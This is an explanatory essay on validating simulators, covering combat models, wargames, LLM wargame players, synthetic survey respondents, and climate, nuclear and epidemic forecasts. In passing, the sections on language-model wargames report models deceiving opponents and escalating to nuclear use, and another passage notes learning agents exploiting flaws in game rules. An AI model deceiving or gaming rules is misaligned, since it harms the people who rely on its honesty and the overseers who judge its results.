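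Dupuy's own models did much better. Lawrence (2010) reports in *A Summation of QJM/TNDM Validation Efforts* that the first version, built from 60 Second World War battles, was "95% accurate" on 21 others. Lawrence, who runs the institute, admits it's unclear what this percentage measures, and suspects that Dupuy's team calculated it after correcting the model on the same battles. In 1979, a revised version predicted the winner in about 85% of 66 battles and estimated casualties with an error of 40% or less, but 35 of the 66 came from the earlier set.

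A 1996 test was more independent because it used data on 76 smaller battles that historians had assembled for other purposes, and nobody adjusted the model beforehand. The testers still worked for the institute, which sells the model. Lawrence judges the model's predictions reasonable in this and later tests. He knows of no Pentagon combat model that has had more than one such test, and most have had none.

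These tests are an achievement, but they don't remove the difficulty of choosing a value for combat effectiveness. For tests on the 1943 Battle of Kursk, the institute set the factor for Soviet troops at 2.5 in one study and then, partly because of the results, at 3.0 in the next. A forecaster has to choose the value before the army has fought, without the record that a historian can study.

The Dupuy Institute also tested simpler rules by comparing force ratios with casualty ratios in 628 battles from 1904 to 1991. It found little support for Lanchester's square law or for several versions of the rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. Force ratios may still matter, but only in combination with many other factors.

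Davis and Blumenthal thought the whole field had this weakness. They argued that the Pentagon was spending heavily on linking models and running them on networks but giving far too little attention to whether the models were right, which they called building on "a base of sand". The first draft of their paper dates from March 1990, before Iraq invaded Kuwait, though people now often cite it in connection with the Gulf War forecasts. Davis and Blumenthal wanted an office to sponsor historical research and comparisons between models. They also doubted whether "validation" was the right word for work with so much uncertainty, and preferred to treat models as a way of exploring possibilities.

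### Human games and the wars that followed

The US Naval War College played more than 300 wargames between the world wars, most of them against Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later wrote that the games had anticipated the war's major events, apart from Japan's kamikaze attacks. Hughes lists many other things they missed, including the Guadalcanal campaign, the advance along the coast of New Guinea, American codebreaking and the shift from battleships to aircraft carriers as the centre of the fleet. After Pearl Harbor, every class of warship except minesweepers changed its function.

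The games still corrected early optimism about a campaign across the Pacific, and together with fleet exercises they taught carrier commanders to find the enemy first and strike with every available aircraft. The officers who had played the games went on to plan and fight the war, so some of the resemblance that Nimitz praised arose because the navy did what it had rehearsed.

Japan's wargames before the Battle of Midway are famous because a presiding officer overruled an umpire. In May 1942, the umpire ruled that land-based American bombers had hit the Japanese carriers nine times and sunk two, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, presiding, reduced the hits to three, which saved *Akagi*, and *Kaga* later returned to the game for the next operation. A month later, Japan lost both ships in the real battle, along with two other carriers.

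The original ruling was not a very good prediction, though. Bombers based on Midway hit none of the Japanese carriers, and dive-bombers from American carriers did the fatal damage. Ugaki had reason to doubt the nine hits, but his decision to return a sunken ship to the game is much harder to defend.

Something similar happened in Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise that cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy force. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic surveillance, then attacked the American fleet with missiles and small boats, sinking 16 ships in the simulation. The organisers restored the fleet and restricted what Van Riper could do, and he stepped down as commander. They had a practical reason to restart, since thousands of real troops were waiting to take part. But because of these changes, the later American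 victory was no longer evidence that the plan worked.

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, US officials warned that Kyiv might fall within days. Kyiv held, and Russian forces withdrew from the area around it within six weeks. The warnings came mainly from intelligence assessments, but they repeated the mistake of 1990. Analysts could count tanks and aircraft much more easily than they could judge how well the two armies would fight.

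A year later, American, British and Ukrainian officers played eight tabletop games to prepare for a Ukrainian offensive. The Washington Post reported in December 2023 that, in the games' best case, Ukrainian forces reached the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days. The real offensive stalled far from the coast. The games were too optimistic even though the planners had a year of data on how both armies fought.

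### Why famous successes are weak evidence

People retell the games that matched a later war and mostly forget the rest. If a college plays 300 games, each with a 1% chance of closely resembling the next war, the chance that at least one will do so is 95%. To calculate a success rate, someone would need a list of all the games and their predictions, written before the war began. Many games remain secret, and many others concern wars that never happened.

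Selective publication adds to the problem. Within days of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, instructors at the US Marine Corps University published an account of a game they had played shortly beforehand, which they thought had much in common with the real fighting. They may well have been right, but if the game had ended with Russian troops in Kyiv, they would have had much less reason to publish it that week.

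Hughes describes a successful forecast made in a course. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, four teams of students spent a weekend estimating how long US forces would take to reach Baghdad and overthrow the government. Their estimates ranged from two to four weeks, and the actual time was three weeks and a day. The students started from historical research showing that armies facing little resistance advance about 25 miles a day, then reduced that rate. The method is plausible, but Hughes chose this example and two others to show that such analysis can work, and does not say how the course's other forecasts turned out.

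### Games as training

Many practitioners would say that games and models shouldn't be judged by a success rate, because they are for exploring choices and training people. Hughes describes a campaign analysis as an "if-then" statement, in which the result would follow if the model and its data were correct. Since neither ever is, analysts should claim only to offer insight. A US Army handbook from the late 1990s, quoted in a reader's comment on Dupuy's talk, says that training simulations must not be used to validate war plans because they leave out too much about leadership, morale and terrain.

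This is a reasonable defence of games for people. A staff can learn to write clear orders and notice a fuel shortage even if the casualty figures are wrong. Players can also use knowledge from outside the game to dismiss a result that makes no sense.

The defence leaves a serious problem for training an AI system by trial and error. Such a system learns from which plan won and by how much, the very results that the handbook warns against relying on. Over millions of games, it could also learn to exploit flaws in the rules, as the hide-and-seek agents did.

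A combat model might still be useful for training if it ranked plans correctly, even if all its totals were wrong. Dupuy's scenarios are encouraging in this respect. Among the ground options, they predicted the most casualties for a frontal assault and the fewest for a long air campaign with raids, followed by a ground attack. The actual campaign resembled the second option and caused far fewer casualties than expected. But the coalition fought the war only once, so there is no way to check the ranking of the plans it rejected.

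### Language models as players and umpires

A serious wargame can occupy dozens of experts for days. Language models could play the same game thousands of times, and since 2024 several groups have studied how the models behave.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, while another language model described the consequences of their actions. All five models tested showed some escalation, even when the scenario began without a conflict, and it was hard to predict when it would happen. Arms races were common, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most erratic, so the way developers train a model affects the result.

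That study had no human players for comparison, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national-security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on many choices but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When a model simulated a team discussion, the team's members agreed with one another far too readily. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This would be a serious fault in a training opponent, since a policy needs practice against enemies who think differently.

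Newer models play better but aren't necessarily more cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games of nuclear crisis against one another. The models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed, and sometimes deceived them. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive under a deadline, so the game's design caused part of the behaviour. It's hard to say how much without human players in the same games to compare.

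Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five language models for free-form advice and measured how much the meaning of the answers varied. Rephrasing a question without changing its meaning, with the models' usual randomness switched off, could alter the advice more than the randomness did when it was on. A policy trained against such a model might learn which phrases make the model back down.

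Models can also act as umpires. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes a system called Snow Globe in which a model, a person or a mixture of the two can fill any role, including the umpire who decides what happens next. This removes the main limit on how many traditionally human-run games a learner could play. Researchers can compare a model's rulings with those of experienced umpires. Close agreement would make the model a cheap replacement for them, but it would not show that the rulings were right, because the accuracy of human umpires is mostly unknown.

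## Simulated people, markets and institutions

Language models can stand in for ordinary people in simulations. In July 2026 the start-up Simile raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation to build AI "twins" that companies survey instead of real consumers (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*). An AI system learning business or politics could try out many prices, speeches or laws on a simulated public. This training would be useful only if the simulated people reacted as real people would, including to things nobody has tried before.

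### From a short prompt to a long interview

The simplest method is a demographic prompt. A researcher tells the model to answer as, say, a 45-year-old woman from Ohio who has a degree and votes Republican, then asks it a survey question. A *digital twin* represents one real person, so its prompt also includes that person's answers to earlier surveys or the transcript of an interview. Researchers can also *fine-tune* a model by training it further on many people's answers.

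To simulate a population, researchers write profiles in the same proportions as the census, ask each simulated person the question and add up the answers. To simulate an experiment, they show different messages to different groups of agents and compare the average responses. The agents can also interact. In a 2023 project by researchers at Stanford and Google, 25 agents shared a simulated town. Each agent had a written memory, which the program searched before every action and summarised from time to time. News of a party spread through the agents' conversations. People judged whether the agents' behaviour was believable, which is a much lower standard than predicting what real residents would do.

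### A thousand interviewed people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared simulations of people with the people themselves. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a widely used survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these tasks two weeks later so that the researchers could measure how consistent their answers were.

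In a later revision, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 predict each person's answers to 150 survey questions. They withheld the answer to each target question and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the interview. The last column below shows each result divided by the participants' own consistency.

| Source of the answer | Matched the person's answer | Relative to own consistency |
|---|---|---|
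| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The 2024 version's well-known figure of 85% was also relative to people's own consistency, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out. Such figures sound better than they are, because predicting the most common answer for everyone already scores 75%. Demographics added almost nothing to that baseline. The interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency, which is a good result.

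The extra information may have helped partly because it resembled the test. The survey answers came from the same kinds of questionnaire as the test questions, and interviewees had directly stated the answers to about one in ten target questions. The extra information did not help in the economic games, which were less like the interview. The average error there was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the error from predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). The simulated players also stayed too close to the choices that would earn the most money.

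### Digital twins on new questions

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of people from their answers to more than 500 questions. They then compared the twins' answers with those the same people gave in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the range of possible answers. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographics, 0.734 for a model told nothing about the person and 0.629 for random answers.

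The twins were somewhat better at capturing differences between people. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. The average was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better overall.

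The twins' answers also varied too little in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of the demographic models than to those of the real people. Too little variation can mislead a company even when the average is right. Suppose that the amount customers would pay for a product follows a bell curve with an average of $50 and a standard deviation of $20. About 6.7% would pay at least $80. If the simulated spread were only 70% of the real one, as in Park and colleagues' demographic simulations, just 1.6% of simulated customers would pay that much, and the company would wrongly conclude that an expensive version had almost no market.

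One of Peng and colleagues' results casts doubt on tests that use famous experiments. The twins showed a strong default effect, people's tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a new version of it. They may therefore have been reproducing published findings rather than the behaviour behind them.

Park and colleagues found the same tendency towards stereotypes in simpler simulations, but their richest ones were closer to the individual than to the demographic prediction. The newer model may explain some of the difference, and the familiar survey questions probably explain some too, since there was no such improvement in the games.

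Opinion polls show a similar pattern. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that simulated respondents came within about two points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and congressional vote choice, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their firm, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. But the Pew Research Center, which does not sell surveys, also found that synthetic polls did a poor job. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), from the same Pew project, adds that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

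Adding more agents does not fix this. If n agents answer independently, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²/n,

where b is the bias they share and σ is the spread of their answers. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. The twins' averages in Peng and colleagues' study were typically off by 0.35 standard deviations, so a random sample of about ten real people would have done roughly as well as the whole population of twins.

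A more cautious design starts with ordinary statistics and uses a model to adjust them. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested this on new questions from familiar surveys. About 4.5% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match a group's real answers, compared with 5.6% if every group were assumed to answer like the country as a whole. Most of the simulation's accuracy therefore came from the national figures.

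### Simulated experiments

A simulation can match people's current opinions without showing what would change them. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this argument. An agent choosing between policies needs to know their effects, so experiments are a more relevant test of the simulation than polls.

*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with 469 measured effects. The model answered as a representative sample of Americans would under each condition, and the researchers compared the average answers across conditions to predict each effect. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of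 0.85 between predicted and real effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not appeared by the end of GPT-4's training data, so memory alone cannot explain it. It was lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, but similar to the correlation for pooled expert forecasts.

The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, even the richest simulations typically exaggerated effects about fivefold. If a simulation exaggerates every effect by the same factor, it still ranks policies correctly but overstates their value. For example, a campaign that must move opinion by at least three points to justify its cost would look worthwhile if the predicted effect was four points, even if the true effect was two.

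Simulations are also worse at predicting interactions, where an effect depends on another factor, as when a tax credit helps poor families more than rich ones. *The AI interviewer* describes a project in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions.

### The Lucas critique

Even a simulator that fits past behaviour perfectly can fail when used to guide policy. As the economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976, people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so a relationship estimated under one policy may change once they learn of a new one.

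Take a simple economy in which

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ),

where u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected, all in per cent. When prices rise faster than expected, firms find that wages have become cheap relative to prices, and they hire more workers. For years the central bank has aimed for 2% inflation, and everyone expects 2%. Actual inflation varies by chance, and an economist notices that unemployment is 4% when inflation is 4%, and 6% when inflation is zero. The data fit the line u = 6 − 0.5π perfectly.

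A government uses this line as its simulator and decides to hold inflation at 6%:

| Period | Inflation | Expected inflation | Simulator's unemployment forecast | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, average year | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| New policy, first year | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| New policy, after people adjust | 6% | 6% | 3% | 5% |

Unemployment ends up where it started, and inflation is three times as high. More data from the old policy would only have made the economist more confident in the wrong line, and so would data from the first year of the new policy, because the forecast for that year was right.

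The problem is less serious for forecasts that assume the old policy will continue, and worst when a system uses the simulator to choose policies. The system looks for the policy that scores best, and the line predicts no unemployment at 12% inflation, so the search moves towards policies unlike any in the data. Those policies are also the most likely to change how people behave. A government that exploits the line between inflation and unemployment makes the line shift, whereas the real floor stays the same when a robot relies on a wrong friction value.

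Lucas's remedy was to model people's goals and constraints and work out how they would behave under each policy. Unlike with a fitted line, a researcher can tell language-model agents about the new policy and let them respond. But their responses are based on text about how people behaved under earlier policies. If they are as rational as the simulated players in the economic games, they might also adjust to the new inflation rate much faster than real workers and firms would.

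### The AI Economist

Researchers at Salesforce built a simulated economy in which people do adjust. In the AI Economist, published in 2020, workers with different skills collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. A planner sets income tax rates and shares the revenue equally. The workers learn by reinforcement learning to earn as much as they can for the effort, and the planner learns to raise

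equality × productivity,

where productivity is total income, and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. The planner would therefore prefer an economy with an income of 80 and equality of 0.7, which scores 56, to one with an income of 100 and equality of 0.5, which scores 50.

The workers and the tax-setter learn at the same time, so each change in taxes changes what the workers should do. To keep training stable, the researchers first trained the workers without taxes and then introduced taxes gradually. The learned tax scored 16% higher than one based on a leading formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though some workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes to pay less tax. In games with human players, a version of the learned tax did about as well as the Saez formula on the same measure.

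This deals with part of Lucas's objection, because the planner can't assume workers will behave as they did under the old tax. But the researchers chose the workers' goals and possible actions. The workers could not emigrate, hire accountants or vote the planner out, so the planner never had to allow for those reactions. The score used to judge outcomes is also open to dispute, since many people would not weigh equality against income by multiplying them.

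### The Fragile Families Challenge

More data about real people has not made individual lives easy to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, reported by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues in 2020, 160 teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They used data on 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

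R² measures how much a model reduces squared error, as a share of the error from predicting the average for everyone. The best models reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller, since √0.8 is about 0.89. The best models were also only slightly better than a simple model that used four variables chosen by an expert.

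The teams used many different methods, yet they tended to make large errors on the same families. This suggests that the information needed to predict those families' outcomes was not in the data, or did not exist yet. For example, a survey taken when a child is nine can't record a parent's illness when the child is 13. Six years is a long time to predict ahead, so the result doesn't show that every human decision is this hard to predict. But it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to simulate a particular minister, rival executive or judge from a long file about their past.

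### Are crowds easier to predict?

Defenders of social simulation reply that most policies depend on how large groups react, and that individual surprises cancel out. If 10,000 people each decide independently, with a 50% chance of saying yes, each decision is unpredictable, but the share who say yes has a standard deviation of only half a percentage point.

The calculation depends on independence. If each pair of decisions has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

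σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With ρ at just 0.05, the standard deviation for the same 10,000 people is about 11 points, and adding millions more hardly reduces it. Shared news or imitation can cause such a correlation. In a 2006 experiment by Salganik and colleagues, more than 14,000 people chose songs to download. Some were in one of eight separate groups, where they could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The crowd's taste was harder to predict when people could influence one another this way, and one song finished first in one group and 40th out of 48 in another.

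Elections are another test of how well simulation predicts aggregates, and it has not yet beaten polling there. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic data with real polls in 14 races. The synthetic data had a typical error of 8.3 points in the winning margin, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day.

The best evidence for the defence comes from economics. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans of recent studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked for the size of each effect. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers released after its training data ended. Its average squared error was 0.021, measured in standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for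 predicting the average effect in the other papers. The forecasts were only slightly too spread out. When one forecast was 0.10 higher than another, the real effect was about 0.086 higher on average. The models' stated uncertainty was also roughly right, and they gave wider ranges for effects that proved harder to predict.

This is strong evidence that many average reactions are predictable. It isn't evidence that simulating people works, because Vivalt asked the models for forecasts directly instead of having them play the participants. An agent could use such forecasts to judge proposed policies without running a simulated society.

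A model that forecasts trials accurately could still be wrong about the larger policies a government might want to test, because most trials treat too few people to change prices, wages or what everyone else expects. If a trial gives job training to 1,000 workers, they may earn more partly by getting jobs that others would have taken. If a national programme trained a million, many of them would compete for the same jobs, and employers might change what they pay.

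## Validating simulators where experiments are impossible

A government cannot test a national training programme on a copy of its economy, so nobody can directly check a simulator's forecast of the programme's effects. Climate scientists, nuclear weapons designers and epidemiologists have similar problems, and have found several indirect ways to decide how far to trust a model.

### Verification, calibration and validation

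Suppose a program calculates how far a block slides across a floor before friction stops it. *Verification* means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, for example by comparing a few of its distances with hand calculations. *Calibration*, which roboticists call system identification, means adjusting the friction coefficient until the simulated distances match recorded ones. *Validation* means testing whether the simulator matches reality well enough for its intended use, for example by sliding the block at speeds not used in calibration.

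A program can solve its equations correctly and still use the wrong ones. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that engineers can verify a program with high confidence and validation is the main bottleneck.

### Why a good fit is not proof

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. Proof requires a closed system, such as formal logic, where nothing outside the stated assumptions can affect the result, and natural systems are open. Many of the paper's examples concern groundwater, which matters for the safety of buried nuclear waste. Hydrologists know the properties of the rock only where they have measured them, and drilling enough holes to measure all of it could change how the water flows.

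If a prediction fails, something in the model is wrong, but it may be hard to tell whether it is the main theory or one of many supporting assumptions. A success is also hard to interpret, because a different model might have made the same prediction, or two errors might have cancelled out. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of someone who promises to stay at home if it rains. Finding that person at home doesn't prove that it is raining. They prefer to say that observations *confirm* a model, because confirmation is a matter of degree.

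Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge that this logic applies to every scientific hypothesis, including the ones engineers use to build bridges. It therefore gives no special reason to distrust any particular simulator. The more practical problem is that very different models can fit the same records equally well.

For example, take a city that pumps its water from an underground reservoir. A simple model is

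yearly change in water level = (R − Q) / S,

where R is the volume of water that rain adds each year, Q is the volume the city pumps out, and S is the volume lost when the level falls by a metre. The city has always pumped 10 million cubic metres a year, and the level has always fallen by 1 metre a year. Model A assumes that R and S are both 5 million cubic metres. Model B assumes that R is 8 million and S is 2 million.

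| Pumping per year (million cubic metres) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (every year so far) | Falls 1 m | Falls 1 m |
| 11 | Falls 1.2 m | Falls 1.5 m |
| 8 | Falls 0.6 m | No change |
| 6 | Falls 0.2 m | Rises 1 m |

Both models fit the past perfectly, but they disagree about whether cutting the pumping to 6 million would save the reservoir. A single year of pumping at 11 million would show which model is right, but another century at the old rate would not. Unlike the people in Lucas's example, who changed their behaviour in response to the new policy, the reservoir behaves exactly as before. The records never showed how it responds to a change in pumping.

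### Substitutes for experiments

The most common substitute for an experiment is *hindcasting*, running a model over a past period and comparing the results with what happened, as Dupuy did with old battles. Its weakness is that modellers usually know the outcome and may have tuned the model to match it.

To guard against this, modellers can calibrate the model on one part of the record and test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues object that hydrological models usually do poorly on such tests and that modellers then adjust them again, which turns the test data into more calibration data. Even without such adjustment, passing may mean little, since Models A and B would both pass a test on any decade with the usual pumping. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what happened after calibration. None of the models had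 predicted accurately, in several cases because the original records were too short to cover the range of natural conditions.

Engineers can also test a simulator's components separately, but sometimes only at a different scale from the model's. Hydrologists, for example, typically measure rock properties on a much smaller scale than the blocks in their models, which can be kilometres across. Components that are reasonable separately can also give erratic results when combined. *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991) cites RAND research on simple combat models with plausible rules, such as withdrawing an army when the enemy outnumbers it by a certain ratio. Tiny changes in the starting numbers could completely change the result.

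Sometimes nature or an accident provides an experiment. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen's group at NASA forecast that the haze would cool the planet by about half a degree, and roughly that much cooling followed. This tested how climate models respond to a sudden change. But the haze cleared within a few years, so the eruption couldn't test how the oceans would respond to a century of warming.

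Experts reviewing a model can catch nonsensical results, but they may also remove surprising results that are true. Hodges says that validation in combat modelling usually consists of checking whether the output looks reasonable and changing the model if it doesn't. After enough rounds of this, the output mostly matches what the experts already believed. Hodges compares the process to making up numbers and keeping only the ones analysts can explain.

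Finally, researchers can compare several models. Agreement is strong evidence if the models' errors are independent, but modelling groups often share code, data and assumptions, and averaging doesn't remove the errors they share. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average of 20 equally accurate models is only about as reliable as the average of two independent ones. For example, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that misjudges the intensity of tropical cyclones. The AI models have trouble with intensity too, so if ten of them agree on a cyclone's strength, they may all have the same error from ERA5.

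### Climate projections and the warming that followed

The fairest test of a model is to publish its prediction and later compare it with what happened. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues checked 17 projections of global average temperature published between 1970 and 2001. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, four predicted too much warming, and three predicted too little.

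A projection can fail because the model's physics is wrong or because its authors guessed wrongly about future emissions. To separate these causes, the researchers calculated how much warming each model produced for a given *forcing*, which is a change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases or other influences:

implied warming from doubling carbon dioxide = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF.

Here ΔT is the warming, ΔF is the change in forcing caused by people, and 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Hansen's 1988 projection, for example, overestimated warming by about 54% in the scenario he considered most plausible, but its forcing grew 27% faster than actual forcing. Adjusting for this (1.54 / 1.27) leaves an overestimate of about 21%, which is within the margin of error.

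The correction didn't make the projections more accurate on average, though. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both with and without the correction. Some projections may therefore have passed the second test only because estimates of past forcing are quite uncertain.

Some of the 1970s models also got the right answer partly because their errors cancelled out, a possibility Oreskes and colleagues had warned about. They left out the time the oceans take to warm up, which made them too sensitive, but also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak.

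This is still an impressive record, especially since many people thought the world was cooling when the first projections appeared. But it concerns a single number for the whole planet, and a model can get that number right while being wrong about rainfall in India, for example.

Researchers are now building AI models of the climate that run much faster than conventional ones. Beucler and colleagues describe a comparison project, AIMIP, in which such models simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 using recorded sea-surface temperatures. Several reproduced the main features of the period, although some underestimated the warming. The researchers also tested the models with the sea-surface temperature raised by the same amount everywhere. Like models A and B, the AI models fitted the past about equally well but gave different results for a change that the records did not contain.

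Greenhouse gases and other influences changed together in the Earth's one recorded history, so a neural network trained on that record may not learn their separate effects. Physics-based models can simulate cases where these influences change separately, and researchers can hold back some of those simulations to test the network. However, Beucler and colleagues point out that passing this test shows only that the network matches the physics-based model, which may itself be wrong about the Earth.

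### Certifying nuclear weapons without exploding them

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2006 report by the US Government Accountability Office, says that confidence in the weapons had relied heavily on the judgement of designers with experience of successful tests. The obstacle to new tests is political. Losey (2025) reports in *Experts* that, if the United States resumed full testing, experts believe other countries would follow and use the results to catch up.

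In 2001, the weapons laboratories began using a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties*, which Goodwin and Juzaitis set out in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed it in 2004. The method divides a weapon's operation into stages, or "gates", each of which works only if some quantity is large enough. The margin M is the gap between the expected value and the minimum needed, and U is the uncertainty about that gap. If the expected value is 10 units, the minimum is 7 and the uncertainty is 1.5, then M/U is 2, whereas a ratio close to 1 would be a warning.

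According to the National Academies, the evidence comes from simulations, data from past tests, expert judgement and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The United States carried out more than 1,000 tests before 1992, so there is a great deal of data to check the simulations against. nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a repost of a Wall Street Journal story, describes a fusion plant under construction in Albuquerque that should allow more component experiments by putting weapon parts under stresses like those of a nuclear blast.

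This method can use a less accurate simulator than exact prediction would require. A 10% error in the simulator is harmless if the margin is 30%. Designers can also widen the margin instead of improving the simulator. The National Academies report that the designers of a proposed warhead, WR-1, started from designs that had already passed tests and changed them to increase a margin.

The National Academies called the method sound and valuable, but the ratio's reliability depends on the list of gates and the estimate of U. If nobody has thought of a particular way for an ageing weapon to fail, the ratio won't reflect it. There have also been no full tests for more than 30 years, so nobody can calculate a success rate for the certified weapons like the one Hausfather and colleagues calculated for climate projections.

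### Epidemic forecasts and lead time

Epidemic modellers had much faster feedback during the COVID-19 pandemic, because they could check their forecasts against official figures every week. In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Massachusetts set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub to collect predictions from many teams. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. The score penalised forecasts for missing the true number and for giving too wide a range.

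Forecasts made four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those made one week ahead. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their 20-week error was 2.9 to 4 times their one-week error.

Combining the models' forecasts, in a way similar to averaging, gave better predictions than any single model. The combined forecast had 39% less error than a baseline that assumed deaths would stay at the latest week's level, and its 95% ranges contained the true number 90% of the time. But the models tended to predict too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. Combining the forecasts did not remove this error because many of the models made it at the same time, even though the teams used different methods and data.

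Forecasts of new cases would have been more useful than forecasts of deaths, because cases rise first, but they were less reliable. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* that the 95% ranges for cases contained the true number less than half the time while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing. In September 2021, the hub stopped including case predictions more than a week ahead in its main combined forecast, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts that December.

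Even accurate forecasts would not have shown that the models could guide policy. The hub collected forecasts of what would happen under whatever policies governments adopted, so its scores don't measure whether a model could predict the effect of closing schools. A model could score well just by relying on the fact that deaths usually follow cases by a few weeks.

Climate projections held up for decades, while epidemic forecasts became much less accurate within a month. The likely reason is that global temperature is a planet-wide average that depends mainly on well-understood physics once emissions are known, whereas an epidemic depends on how people behave, and they may change their behaviour after seeing a forecast. Simulators of wars and economies have the same difficulty, and their builders have neither weekly results to correct them with nor 1,000 earlier tests to learn from.

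### What a bad model is good for

Hodges calls a model "bad" if data contradict it, if part of it is grossly implausible, or if nobody has the data to check it. He considered most combat models bad in this sense, but identified six legitimate uses for them:

1. organising data, or giving people a reason to collect better data;
2. running part of an automatic system, provided that people judge the system by its real results;
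3. showing that a conclusion holds even under assumptions that are unfavourable to it;
4. suggesting ideas that people then check in some other way;
5. illustrating an idea in order to sell it;
6. training people to behave in a particular way.

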